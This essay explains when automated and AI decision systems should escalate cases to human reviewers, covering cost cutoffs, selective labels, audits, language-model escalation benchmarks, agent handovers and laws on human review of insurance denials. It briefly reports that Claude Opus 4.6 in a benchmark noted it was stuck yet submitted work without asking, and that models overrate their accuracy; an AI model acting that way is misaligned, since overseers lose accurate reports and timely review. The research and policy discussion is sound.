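About 3 percent more work makes the average post take seven times as long. A manager who looked only at staff hours would have approved the move because Texas had enough people. The paper's plots use simulated data with disguised scales, so the direction of such results is more reliable than their exact size.

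Facebook also changed the order of review. One formula ranked urgent reports by the probability that a post would need escalation plus a term that grew with the time it had waited. When waiting time had more weight, fewer posts missed their deadline, but urgent ones waited longer. Another formula, for posts that were spreading quickly, multiplied predicted views by a weight for topics such as health and elections.

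Under strict ranking, reviewers may never get to the lower-ranked queues. In one simulation, Makhijani and colleagues compared strict ranking with a rule that reserved 40 percent of reviewers' picks for a middle-ranked group of queues and 60 percent for the groups above and below it. Strict ranking produced more valuable reviews when staff were scarce. With more staff, the 40/60 rule did better because reviewers reached important posts in the lowest-ranked group sooner.

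### When no reviewer is free

The queue will sometimes be full, however well a firm sets its cutoffs. The system then has to approve the request, deny it, or hold it until a reviewer is available. Suppose all the shop's reviewers are away for a day, leaving 500 payments at p = 0.03 and 250 at p = 0.10. About 40 of these payments are fraudulent and 710 are honest.

| What the shop does | Cost to the shop | What happens to others |
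|---|---|---|
| Approve them all | $20,000 | Cardholders have to dispute 40 fraudulent charges |
| Deny them all | $35,500 | 710 honest customers can't complete their purchase |
| Take the cheaper automatic decision on each | $18,750 | 15 fraudulent charges go through and 225 honest customers can't complete their purchase |
| Hold them for a day | $10,850 | 710 honest customers wait, and 142 of them leave |

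The last row assumes that 20 percent of honest customers cancel and that a perfect reviewer checks all 750 payments the next day at $5 each. On these figures, holding the payments is the cheapest choice unless more than about 42 percent of honest customers cancel. But it requires 75 spare hours of reviewer time that day. If reviewers are already fully booked, the backlog moves to the day after and more customers leave.

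A hold also requires that nothing irreversible happens during the wait. The shop can delay shipping, but a post has to be either visible or hidden. Leaving it visible approves it for now and can harm viewers, while hiding it denies it for now and can harm its author.

*SARC* (2026), a framework for supervising AI agents, compares the expected wait for review with the time left to undo the action. If a company can recall an agent's email for 10 minutes and the average review takes an hour to start, reviewing the email after it is sent achieves little. *SARC* requires the system to deny the action when nobody can review it in time. This rule is sensible if a mistaken denial only makes the agent look for another route, as in Claude Code. It would be expensive for the shop, where denying everything costs almost twice as much as the best automatic decisions.

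Saketos and colleagues do the opposite and accept the language model's answer whenever the queue is full. In fraud prevention, a criminal could easily exploit automatic approval by filling the queue with dozens of harmless but suspicious-looking orders, then placing the fraudulent one. Using the switching point of p = 0.09 as the only cutoff prevents this for the riskiest payments, but a fraud at p = 0.05 would still get through.

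A firm's accounts leave out most of what other people lose, whether they are the lender's refused applicants or Medicare patients who wait longer for treatment. Firms therefore have a reason to prefer whichever default shifts losses to other people. Recording the age of waiting cases, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends, would at least show how often people wait and for how long.

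### A denied loan never defaults

Reviews also produce training data, so a shortage of reviewers affects future decisions as well as current ones. Software can be trained to avoid past mistakes only if somebody finds out the right answer, and an automatic decision often prevents that. A lender discovers that it approved a bad loan when the borrower defaults, but it never finds out that an applicant it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels.

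Outcomes can be missing for most applications. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) uses records from Santander Consumer Bank Nordics, which accepted 126,520 credit card applications, or 35 percent of those it received online. About 12 percent of the accepted customers defaulted. The other 65 percent of applications have no outcome. In the paper's other data set, the lender accepted only 9 percent of applications.

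For loans and payments, missing labels affect the upper cutoff much more than the lower one. Wrong approvals just below the lower cutoff eventually show up as defaults or disputed charges, but wrong denials just above the upper cutoff produce no such record, so the shop's estimate of p could be badly wrong there for years. A content platform may learn little from either decision, apart from what users report or appeal.

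Suppose the shop's model gives payments from a certain country an 85 percent chance of fraud when the true figure is 20 percent. At $5 a review, the shop would send these payments to a perfect reviewer and soon discover the error. But with the reviewer who misses 20 percent of frauds, the upper cutoff is 0.29, so the software denies all these payments. Each denial costs the shop an average of $40 in lost profit, and the shop gets no new data that could reveal the error.

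### Guessing the missing answers

Lenders have tried to fill the gap with reject inference, which estimates how refused applicants would have behaved. The simplest version uses the current model to label refused applicants as good or bad, then trains a new model on everyone. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, point out that errors in the current model can spread to the new one.

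Parceling is meant to correct for this by assuming that refused applicants are riskier than accepted ones with the same score. If 20 percent of accepted applicants in a score range defaulted, the lender might assume 30 percent for the refused ones and label 300 of every 1,000 refused applicants as defaulters. This helps if 30 percent is about right, but the lender has no data to check it.

Another method gives more weight to accepted applicants who resemble the refused ones. But if the lender never accepts anyone with a certain kind of record, there are no applicants with that record to weight.

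Human review makes it harder to estimate how refused applicants would have repaid. If software makes every decision from the same recorded facts, accepted and refused applicants with identical records should repay at the same rate, so a statistician can use one group to learn about the other. But a loan officer may refuse an applicant after a worrying phone call that never enters the data. The applicants the officer accepts are then safer than refused applicants with the same records. Such outside information makes review valuable, but it also makes the results misleading about other applicants unless the officer records the reason for each decision.

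Disagreement between reviewers can help fill in missing outcomes. In 2017, Lakkaraju and colleagues suggested comparing decision-makers who handle similar groups of cases, according to *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026). If one officer approves 60 percent of applicants and another approves 40 percent, the first officer's borrowers include many whom the second would have refused, and their repayments show whether those refusals would have been mistakes. Applicants whom both officers refuse still have no outcome. The same paper reports that Crook and Banasik tested the assumption behind reject inference in 2004 and found that it held only under narrow conditions.

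Kozodoi and colleagues could test reject inference unusually well because they had data on loans that a lender had approved at random. They found that it has only modest potential to improve a lender's model. Testing a model only on accepted applicants overstates its accuracy, because the riskiest cases are missing from the test.

They gained more from correcting how they evaluated the model. Their method starts with prior estimates of how likely each refused applicant was to default, uses these to draw many possible sets of outcomes, and averages the model's performance across them. Using this average to choose how many applicants to accept raised profit by about 8 percent. A lender may therefore gain more from measuring its model's performance accurately than from trying to train a better model on guessed outcomes.

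### Making the software ask

Another approach is to choose reviews partly for what the software will learn from them. Saketos and colleagues found that a method that treats its accuracy estimates as exact can get stuck. If the first few reviews at some confidence level happen to show correct answers, the software estimates high accuracy there and stops requesting reviews. It then gets no more labels at that level, so it can't correct the estimate if it is too high.

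On one set of math problems, repeated runs of this method sent between 15 and 31 percent of problems to the expert. The excess cost over 100,000 problems ranged from 11 to 10,658, and runs that sent fewer problems to the expert tended to do worse.

The proposed solution is to act on a pessimistic estimate of the language model's accuracy. Before any reviews at a given confidence level, the software treats the model as always wrong at that level. If the first three reviews all show correct answers, the estimate is only about 1 percent, because three successes are weak evidence. After 100 correct answers in a row, it reaches 87 percent. With the costs in the main tests, if the model were always right at a given level, the software would need about 40 reviews before it stopped requesting them. The most cautious version had an average excess cost of 299 on the same math problems, compared with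 1,141 for the method that relied on its early estimates.

Caution added cost on these problems, though, because the model's stated confidence was already fairly accurate, and a rule that relied on it had an excess cost of only 102. On the medical questions, where stated confidence was nearly useless, the same rule had an excess cost of 1,366, compared with 101 for the cautious method. A firm that doesn't know whether its model's stated confidence is accurate has good reason to pay for the extra reviews.

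Lykouris and Weng show that sending uncertain cases to human reviewers may not be enough if important cases compete for the same reviewers. In their example, half of text posts and 95 percent of videos are harmful. Videos attract views for a much shorter time, so reviewing one prevents less harm. Reviewers always work on the longest queue, which is always the text queue, so they never review a video. The software has no data on videos and leaves them all up.

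One solution is a separate queue that holds only one post. A post goes there when the software can't yet determine whether posts of its type are harmful on average, and reviewers must take it before anything else. In a simulation of 100,000 periods, the version without this queue reviewed no videos, while the version with it soon learned to remove them. The number of forced reviews grows only with the logarithm of the number of periods, so they take up a shrinking share of reviewers' time.

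### What a random audit adds

Both methods stop sending a kind of case to reviewers once they have enough evidence about it, and both assume that the evidence stays valid. Fraudsters change their methods, so a type of payment that was safe last spring may not be safe now. Wang and Rachev's policy responds to such changes, but it assumes that the software already detects when it has become less reliable.

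The shop can get that information from a random audit, which sends a random sample of automatic decisions to a person, whatever the value of p. For the payments that the model wrongly rated at 85 percent, 20 audits would cost $100. The model would predict 17 frauds, and a careful reviewer would find about 4. Audits of approved payments are less informative because disputed charges eventually reveal most wrong approvals, but audits can expose a new kind of fraud weeks earlier.

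The sample has to be random. The review band holds only payments the software scored as doubtful, so reviewers' results on them are weak evidence about the payments it scored with confidence. In Facebook's simulations, reviewers measured the classifiers' accuracy by checking a sample of the posts the classifiers had flagged. As the sample grew, the share of misjudged posts fell.

Suppose the shop can do 500 reviews a day with the error-prone reviewer. It automatically denies 250 payments a day, about 100 of them from honest customers. Auditing 10 of the denied payments each day costs $50. It also displaces 10 ordinary reviews, each of which would have saved about $4.60 net of its own cost, so the total cost is about $96 a day. After 30 days, the shop has audited 300 denials and can estimate the share that came from honest customers to within about 6 percentage points.

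The shop should correct that estimate for the reviewer's mistakes. If 40 percent of these payments are honest, a reviewer who misses 20 percent of frauds and denies 5 percent of honest payments would judge about 50 percent of the payments to be honest. If the shop has measured both error rates with planted cases, it can recover the true share by subtracting 0.20 from 0.50 and dividing by 0.75, which gives 0.40.

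For loans, even a perfect correction leaves only a reviewer's opinion about whether the applicant will repay. Testing that opinion requires making the loan, and *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) notes that lending to a random sample is very costly because it includes high-risk applicants. If the lender from the first example approved 100 applicants at p = 0.30, it would lose about $12,000 on defaults and earn $7,000 on the rest, a net cost of $5,000 for an estimate of their default rate accurate to within about 9 percentage points. The lender could reduce the cost by making smaller loans, or by sampling mostly applicants just above the cutoff, where a better estimate is most likely to change its decisions.

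## Whether language models weigh the cost of escalating

A programmer can look up and change the online shop's cutoffs, but a language model that decides requests may have no such numbers. Whether or not the operator states the price of a review in the prompt (the model's written instructions), the model has to estimate p, its own chance of being right, unless something else supplies it. The model can get that estimate wrong, or get it right and then fail to factor in the price.

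### Eight models with no stated price

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested eight models on records of human decisions. The models predicted whether a lender approved a loan, whether crowd-workers called a Wikipedia comment toxic, whether a guest kept a hotel booking, and which of two films a viewer preferred. A fifth data set, on whom a self-driving car should save in a crash, served as a secondary check.

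Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read a case and predicted the human decision. It also got a hint about similar cases, for example that 91 percent of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. In the second, the model saw its prediction and chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a person. The hint gave every model an outside estimate of its accuracy, so differences in escalation should mostly reflect how cautious each model is.

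Under Chow's rule, the model should act only when its chance of being right is at least 1 − c/A, where c is the cost of a review and A is the cost of an error. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the threshold is 75 percent.

The first prompts mentioned no costs, so there was no correct threshold for escalating. The researchers instead estimated each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the cases. The last column below shows the review cost that each threshold implies.

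| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied price of a review if an error costs $100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | $47 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | $44 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | $19 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | $15 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | $9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | $8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | Below zero |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | Below zero |

A threshold can exceed 100 percent because the researchers fitted a straight line to each model's results. Based on that line, a model with such a threshold would escalate more than half its cases even if it were always right.

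Neither a model's size nor its maker predicts its threshold. GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini both come from OpenAI, but their thresholds are 38 points apart. A firm that replaced one with the other and kept the same prompt could end up sending far more or far fewer cases to human review.

Most approve-or-deny systems also need separate thresholds for approving and denying. At $10 a review, the shop should automatically approve a payment only if it is at least 98 percent likely to be honest, but deny one that is at least 80 percent likely to be fraudulent. A model that used GPT-5-nano's 91 percent threshold for both decisions would approve a payment with a 5 percent chance of fraud, at an expected loss of $25, instead of sending it to a $10 review. It would also send a payment with an 85 percent chance of fraud to review, although denying it would have an expected loss of only $7.50.

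### How accurate the models took themselves to be

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the hint and compared escalation rates. If a model escalates 30 percent of loan cases both without a hint and with one suggesting 85 percent accuracy, they infer that it estimates its own accuracy at 85 percent. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type (66 percent). Average self-estimates ranged from 76 percent for Llama 3.3 70B to 97 percent for Mixtral 8x7B, while actual average accuracy was between 75 and 80 percent.

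GPT-5-mini's estimates of its own accuracy averaged 80 percent, close to its actual accuracy of 78 percent, but they were up to 38 points too low on loan applications and up to 27 points too high on Wikipedia comments. A firm that used the model for both jobs would tend to pay for needless loan reviews and miss moderation errors. If both jobs shared one threshold, moving it up or down would fix one problem and worsen the other.

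The method is indirect, since the models never stated these estimates. A hint might make a model more cautious just by mentioning that predictions can fail, and the method would then count the model's behavior without the hint as overconfidence. Overconfident models can also escalate a lot. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest self-estimate and a threshold above 100 percent, so a firm has to measure both the self-estimate and the threshold.

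### Putting the price in the prompt

In the next test, two of the models received a prompt that set the cost of acting on a wrong answer at four times the cost of escalating. The table shows how often their choices matched the 75 percent rule. "Reasoning" means the model works through intermediate steps before it answers.

| Added to the basic test | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.0% | 64.7% |
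| Stated cost | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Stated cost and reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the cost helped Qwen3.5-9B only when the model could also reason about it. GPT-5-mini improved with the stated cost alone, perhaps because OpenAI doesn't let users turn its reasoning off completely. The first and third rows are more a baseline than a failure, because those prompts didn't include the cost ratio used in scoring.

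Models do worse when they also have to estimate their own accuracy. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, exam questions that they could answer or decline. A right answer earned 1 point, declining earned zero, and the penalty for a wrong answer ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99 percent sure. The models declined hardly any more often as the penalty rose, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide.

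The researchers then applied the rule outside the model, using the model's stated confidence. On the hardest exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score (scaled by the size of the penalty) from −0.54 to −0.09 and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17. All ten models improved, but because their stated confidence was too high, they all still scored below the zero they would have earned by declining every question.

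*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposed that test prompts state how confident a model must be to answer. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tried this on 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a stated threshold of 75 percent, the models declined 20 percent of questions. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91 percent. But raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent with that line in place lowered the share of questions declined by 0.8 points, although a higher threshold should have increased it. A high escalation rate is therefore poor evidence that a model is weighing the cost of escalating.

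Moon also told the models how likely their answer was to be correct, so they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. The small models still barely responded to the threshold. Two larger ones, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did respond, but their decisions about their own answers hardly changed when the threshold did. More capable models may do better. Moon reports that in an earlier test, four frontier models declined more questions as the threshold rose, although at thresholds of 75 and 90 percent all four would have scored higher by declining every question.

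Newer models seem to respond to the size of a possible harm. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) measured how often models inspected safety evidence before they acted. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 96 percent of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72 percent, GPT-5.5 in 68 percent and o3 in 48 percent. Every model inspected the evidence more often when the potential harm was more severe, as it should. But inspecting evidence doesn't use a person's time, so these rates are weak evidence of how the models would treat a $10 review.

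### Training a model to do the calculation

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, training it further on examples that showed how to read the accuracy from the hint, work out the error rate, multiply it by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1, the cost of a review. At 80 percent accuracy and a ratio of 4, acting costs 0.20 × 4 = 0.8 reviews on average, so the model should act. The training used three of the data sets and cost ratios from 2 to 50.

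The fine-tuned model then made the right choice almost 100 percent of the time. Its only error was on a case exactly at the threshold. It did equally well on the film data, which was not used in training. When the researchers removed the hint, accuracy fell to about 84 percent on the two data sets they checked, hotel bookings and loans.

Without the hint, the model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75 and 85 percent. Any figure in that range leads to acting at ratios of 2 and 4 and escalating at 8 and above, regardless of the case. This works well at the extremes. At a ratio of 50, for instance, the model should act only on cases with at least 98 percent accuracy, so escalating everything is nearly always right. At a ratio of 4, where the right choice depends on the case, the model was right only 48 to 68 percent of the time, compared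 with about 50 percent for a coin toss.

So the training taught the model to use an estimate of its accuracy, but not to produce one. The score near 100 percent is less impressive than it looks, because one line of code gives the same answer from the same two numbers. A firm that has measured its model's accuracy on each type of case can put the threshold in that code. Bachar and colleagues did something similar, using a separate model to estimate the chance of error.

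Moon tried to train models to make the decision without giving them the accuracy in the prompt. One open model, OLMo 3 7B, learned from examples with thresholds of 50 and 90 percent. It then answered 31 percent of questions at a threshold of 50 percent but only 17 percent at a threshold of 30 percent, although a lower threshold should lead to more answers. At a threshold of 75 percent it answered 1 percent of questions, but more than 93 percent when "Keep your reply to a few words" was added to the prompt. Training on four thresholds put the answer rates in the right order, but the same added line still undid the model's caution.

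A threshold outside the model avoids these reversals, but it must be calibrated on suitable data. When Moon calibrated one on a set of trivia questions and applied it to a different set at 75 percent, the threshold did worse than declining every question.

### Handing over partway through a task

An agent that works through many steps can also escalate before it finishes. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) gives a rule for escalating to a stronger language model partway through a task. The same formula could also describe escalating to a person.

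Let b be the agent's current chance of finishing correctly and q the stronger model's chance. A handover costs c, a wrong final answer costs L, and each of the n remaining steps costs k. Handing over now costs c + (1 − q)L on average, and finishing alone costs nk + (1 − b)L. The agent should hand over when

b < q − c/L + nk/L.

With a perfect helper and no steps left, the threshold becomes 1 − c/L, as in *Act or Escalate?*. In Shaikh's simulation, q is 0.90, c is 0.15, L is 1, k is 0.002 and the task has 40 steps, so the threshold falls from 0.828 after the first step to 0.75 at the end.

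This formula compares handing over now with never handing over, so it ignores the option of waiting. The simulated agent starts with a 60 percent chance of success, and the formula makes it hand over 62 percent of tasks after one step. But another step costs only 0.002 and may show whether the work is going well. A rule that accounts for this keeps the threshold between 0.02 and 0.08 for most of the task, then raises it to 0.75 at the last step. With this rule, the agent handed over 40 percent of tasks instead of 68 percent, and accuracy was 96.0 percent instead of 93.4 percent, at a lower cost.

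The software estimates b by tracking how uncertain the model is about each successive token, or fragment of a word. It learns from past tasks how those signals relate to success. The method fails when the agent is confidently wrong. When 30 percent of the simulated failures gave the same signals as successes, accuracy fell from 95.2 to 85.7 percent, and the agent handed over fewer tasks although it needed just as much help.

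Shaikh then tested the idea on 257 short programming problems with two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. Alone, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 62.3 percent and the 7-billion-parameter model solved 80.9 percent. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the small model handed 37 percent of problems to the larger one, on average 29 percent of the way through. The pair solved 74.7 percent and generated about as many tokens as the small model does alone. Letting the small model finish every problem before deciding took 41 percent more tokens for about the same accuracy.

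The saving in money would be smaller than the saving in tokens, because stopping early saves only the smaller model's tokens, which cost less than the larger model's. If the helper were a person paid $10 per review, the saved tokens would hardly reduce the total cost. The test also used a fixed threshold, so it doesn't show what the changing threshold would add.

The results also show that q is easy to overestimate. The larger model solved 81 percent of all problems but only 56 percent (54 of 97) of those the small model failed. An agent hands over mostly hard cases, so the formula should use the helper's accuracy on those cases.

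Unfinished work can add to the cost of escalating. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) tested coding agents that passed a task to a stronger model along with the record of their work so far. For two pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Luna with Sol, the handover recovered less than half of the stronger model's advantage. With the Claude pair, starting over with Opus 4.7 cost less and solved more tasks than handing over the work. Condensing the record before the handover raised that pair's recovered share from 47 to 60 percent. A person would probably also need longer to catch up the further the agent had gone, so c may rise during a task.

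### Agents that ask people for information

Coding agents such as Claude Code can also ask the user a question and then continue working. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed several essential facts from each of 300 programming and database tasks. Agents could ask for the missing facts, and a language model with prepared replies answered in place of a person.

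| Database tasks | Solved with all the facts | Solved when it had to ask | Missing facts it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% |

Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway. In those cases, it estimated a low chance of success but didn't ask a question.

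Trinh and colleagues improved this by training a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each useful question and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. Taken alone, these values make a question worth asking if it has more than a 25 percent chance of being useful. The trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database tasks also helped with programming. But the values are fixed in training, so they can't reflect whether the user is idle or in a meeting.

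Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, tested newer models on 43 planning tasks such as routing vehicles and assigning staff. A simulated operator, modeled on 79 sessions with real people, knew facts that the models lacked. Some of these facts changed the best plan, while others sounded just as important but did not affect it. Asking about the second kind has no value, just as human review has no value when it can't change the decision.

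GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash learned between 39 and 52 percent of the facts that mattered and between 32 and 41 percent of those that didn't. A fourth model, GLM-5.3 Flash, asked almost no questions. GPT-6.1 Sol did best, but its first plan was unworkable on 58 percent of tasks. On most of the largest tasks, it asked roughly 11 questions each time and showed no clear preference for the useful facts. The operator could send only 15 messages, but individual questions had no cost attached, so these results measure how well the models choose questions, not whether they weigh the cost of asking.

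Other researchers leave that calculation to a separate program. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an assistant that simulates the answers a user might give, estimates how much they would improve its action, and asks only if the gain exceeds the cost of asking.

The cost of asking a person also depends on whether other agents are asking the same person. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study several agents that share one person, with separate costs for notifying the person, for the time an answer takes, and for the delay to each task. An agent with other work to do may be better off asking early, because the person can reply while it works. It can also keep searching for the answer and withdraw the question if it finds one.

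They prove that no policy that scores each agent separately is always optimal, because each question delays the others. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. On 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its average cost was 18 to 31 percent lower than that of three common rules for when to ask. A central controller decides when to ask, using known or estimated chances that a search will succeed. The language models therefore don't have to estimate the cost of an interruption, which changes whenever another agent's question joins the queue.

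## When the law requires a person to review denials

Unlike the operators in the examples so far, many American health insurers can't choose freely between approving, denying and paying for a review. Their software may approve a treatment request on its own, but a clinician has to make or confirm any denial on medical grounds. This makes denials more expensive, though how much more depends on what the clinician does before signing.

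### A rule for denials only

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another qualified professional may make that decision. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed related laws in 2025, and *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox* (Kuzma, 2026) also lists Washington.

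The wording of state laws affects how much human review they require. Nebraska prohibits using an algorithm as the sole basis for a denial, which might allow a doctor simply to confirm the algorithm's recommendation. Texas forbids an automated system to make a denial, even in part. Arizona's law, which took effect in July 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent medical judgment.

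State insurance laws generally don't apply to traditional Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and disabled people, or to employers that pay their workers' medical bills directly. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare, federal rules require a physician or other suitable professional to review a medical denial before the plan issues it. Federal rules also require employer plans to consult a health professional when a member appeals such a denial, which helps only the people who appeal. According to Kuzma, a federal rule now gives the insurers it covers 72 hours to decide an urgent request and seven days to decide a standard one.

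In Europe, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers approvals as well as denials. It gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that other laws authorize. Even under a contract or consent, people can demand human intervention and contest the result, though few would contest an approval. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily, so a bank employee's signature may not be enough to avoid Article 22. The AI Act also requires high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness, to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, but it doesn't require a person to review every denial. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date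 for these duties, but the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to postpone them.

### What happens to the cutoffs

Without automatic denial, the system can only approve a case or send it to a person. If the reviewer never errs, the system should approve when p is below c/A and send every other case to review. This rule has no upper cutoff and does not depend on D, the cost of a wrong denial.

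Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 requests a day with the same risks and costs as the online shop's payments, so a false approval costs $500 and a wrong denial costs $50. At these costs, a review is worth at most $45.45. If a doctor's review costs $60, an insurer that is free to choose reviews nothing. Under the mandate, it approves requests with a risk below 60/500 = 0.12 and reviews the rest.

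| Chance that the request ought to be denied | Requests | Free choice | Mandate | Added cost to the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% or less | 9,500 | Approve | Approve | $0 |
| 10% | 250 | Deny | Approve | $1,250 |
| 40% | 150 | Deny | Review | $4,500 |
| 85% | 60 | Deny | Review | $3,150 |
| 97% | 40 | Deny | Review | $2,340 |

The insurer now reviews 250 requests a day, and its costs rise by $11,240. It approves the 250 requests at p = 0.10 that it used to deny, and does so without review, because approving one loses $50 on average while reviewing one costs $60. About 225 of these requests are proper and 25 are not.

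A higher review price normally leads to more automatic approvals and denials, but under the mandate it can only lead to more automatic approvals. At $250 a review, the cutoff would be 0.50, and the insurer would approve requests that were 40 percent likely to be improper. When reviews are cheap, the mandate has little effect. At $10 a review, it adds 100 reviews to the 900 that the insurer would have bought anyway, for an extra $490 a day.

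Reviewer mistakes make the mandate more expensive. With the shop's error-prone reviewer, who misses 20 percent of bad requests, each request at p = 0.85 costs about $145, compared with $7.50 for an automatic denial. The mandate prevents the operator from letting the software overrule that reviewer's approvals when p is high.

### When a review is only a signature

These figures apply only if the insurer pays for a real review. At $200 an hour, $60 buys 18 minutes of a doctor's time. But if the law requires only that a doctor sign the denial, the insurer can pay for just a second or two of that time.

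Let t be the cost of a signature from a doctor who always agrees with the software. A signed denial then costs t + (1 − p)D on average, so the insurer should approve requests with p below (D + t)/(A + D) and have the doctor sign denials for the rest. If signing takes 1.2 seconds, t is about 7 cents and the cutoff is 0.091, almost the same as without the law. The insurer denies the same 500 requests as before, and compliance costs it about $33 a day instead of $11,240.

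The figure of 1.2 seconds comes from *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), an investigation for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, used a system called PxDx to compare each test or procedure on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which the company would pay. Mismatches went to a company doctor, who could reject them in batches without opening a patient's file. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. The company expected only about 5 percent of patients to appeal.

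Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine, low-cost tests, and that nobody goes without care because the reviews happen after treatment. The second point is partly fair, since these patients risked a bill rather than a missed treatment. Quick reviews may also be reasonable when a mismatch is strong evidence against a claim. At p = 0.97, a $60 review prevents an average loss to the insurer of only $1.50. But a quick review still isn't what a patient would expect from a policy that promises a doctor's decision.

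Leaders of a House committee asked Cigna for documents in May 2023, and patients sued in California that July. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed part of the case but let other claims proceed. At that stage, the judge accepted the patients' argument that their plans reserved decisions on medical necessity for a medical director, and that leaving those decisions to an algorithm conflicted with the plans' terms. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* describes lawsuits and congressional investigations involving other insurers, over algorithms that sharply increased denials of care after hospital stays, often without human oversight.

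### Medicare's WISeR pilot

The main test of the one-sided rule is in traditional Medicare, which had rarely required doctors to get approval in advance. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers treatments that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds. One technology company in each state reviews doctors' requests for approval. A doctor can skip the request and treat the patient first, but the company then reviews the bill before Medicare pays it.

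CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) requires the company to have a clinician conduct a medical review before it denies a request. CMS expects an answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. Approvals don't need this review, and the aim stated in CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* is "auto-approvals" wherever possible. In Texas, Cohere Health runs the reviews and sends the requests its AI flags to a clinician, according to the Texas Medical Association's *WISeR's Texas Administrators Coordinate with TMA to Ease Transition*. A CMS fact sheet for doctors explains that the clinicians work for the vendors.

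A system that can only approve automatically can fall back on approving every request when it isn't ready. EFF, a digital-rights group that sued CMS for the program's records, found that Ohio's vendor, Innovaccer, warned CMS about a month before launch that its software was unfinished. Innovaccer planned to approve every request until the software worked.

The clinician requirement does not apply when a vendor dismisses a request because it is a duplicate, lacks billing details or falls outside the program, and nobody checks whether the patient needs the treatment. The vendor earns nothing from a dismissal, so it has little reason to abuse this exemption, but a patient whose clinic left out a billing detail still has to wait for a new request.

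### What a vendor earns from a denial

CMS pays vendors a share of the spending that their denials prevent, and nothing for approvals. Suppose Medicare spends an average of $1,000 on a treatment in some region and already denied 5 percent of claims for it in 2025. Under the guide's formula, CMS subtracts that 5 percent and pays the vendor 25 percent of the remaining $950, or $237.50 per denial.

The vendor can therefore expect to profit from a $60 clinician review whenever a denial has more than about a 25 percent chance of standing. The review requirement discourages denials mainly for cheap treatments. For a $200 treatment, the fee would be $47.50, so the vendor would lose money on the review even if every denial stood.

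CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists several safeguards against wrong denials. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, at the vendor's expense, and can ask to discuss the request with a clinician. The vendor gets at most one fee per patient for a given treatment and loses it if a resubmission or appeal succeeds. CMS also audits decisions, reduces fees for poor accuracy or slow answers, and can expel a vendor.

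The fee reduction is a weak deterrent because even the lowest quality score cuts payments by only 10 percent, to $213.75 in this example. Suppose 100 doubtful requests come in, of which 60 are improper and 40 are proper. A vendor that decides all of them correctly earns 60 × $237.50 = $14,250. A vendor that denies all 100 and receives the lowest score earns more, unless patients and doctors get at least 83 percent of the 40 wrong denials reversed. This comparison leaves out the cost of handling resubmissions and the threat of expulsion. Expulsion is probably the stronger deterrent because it puts six years of income at risk.

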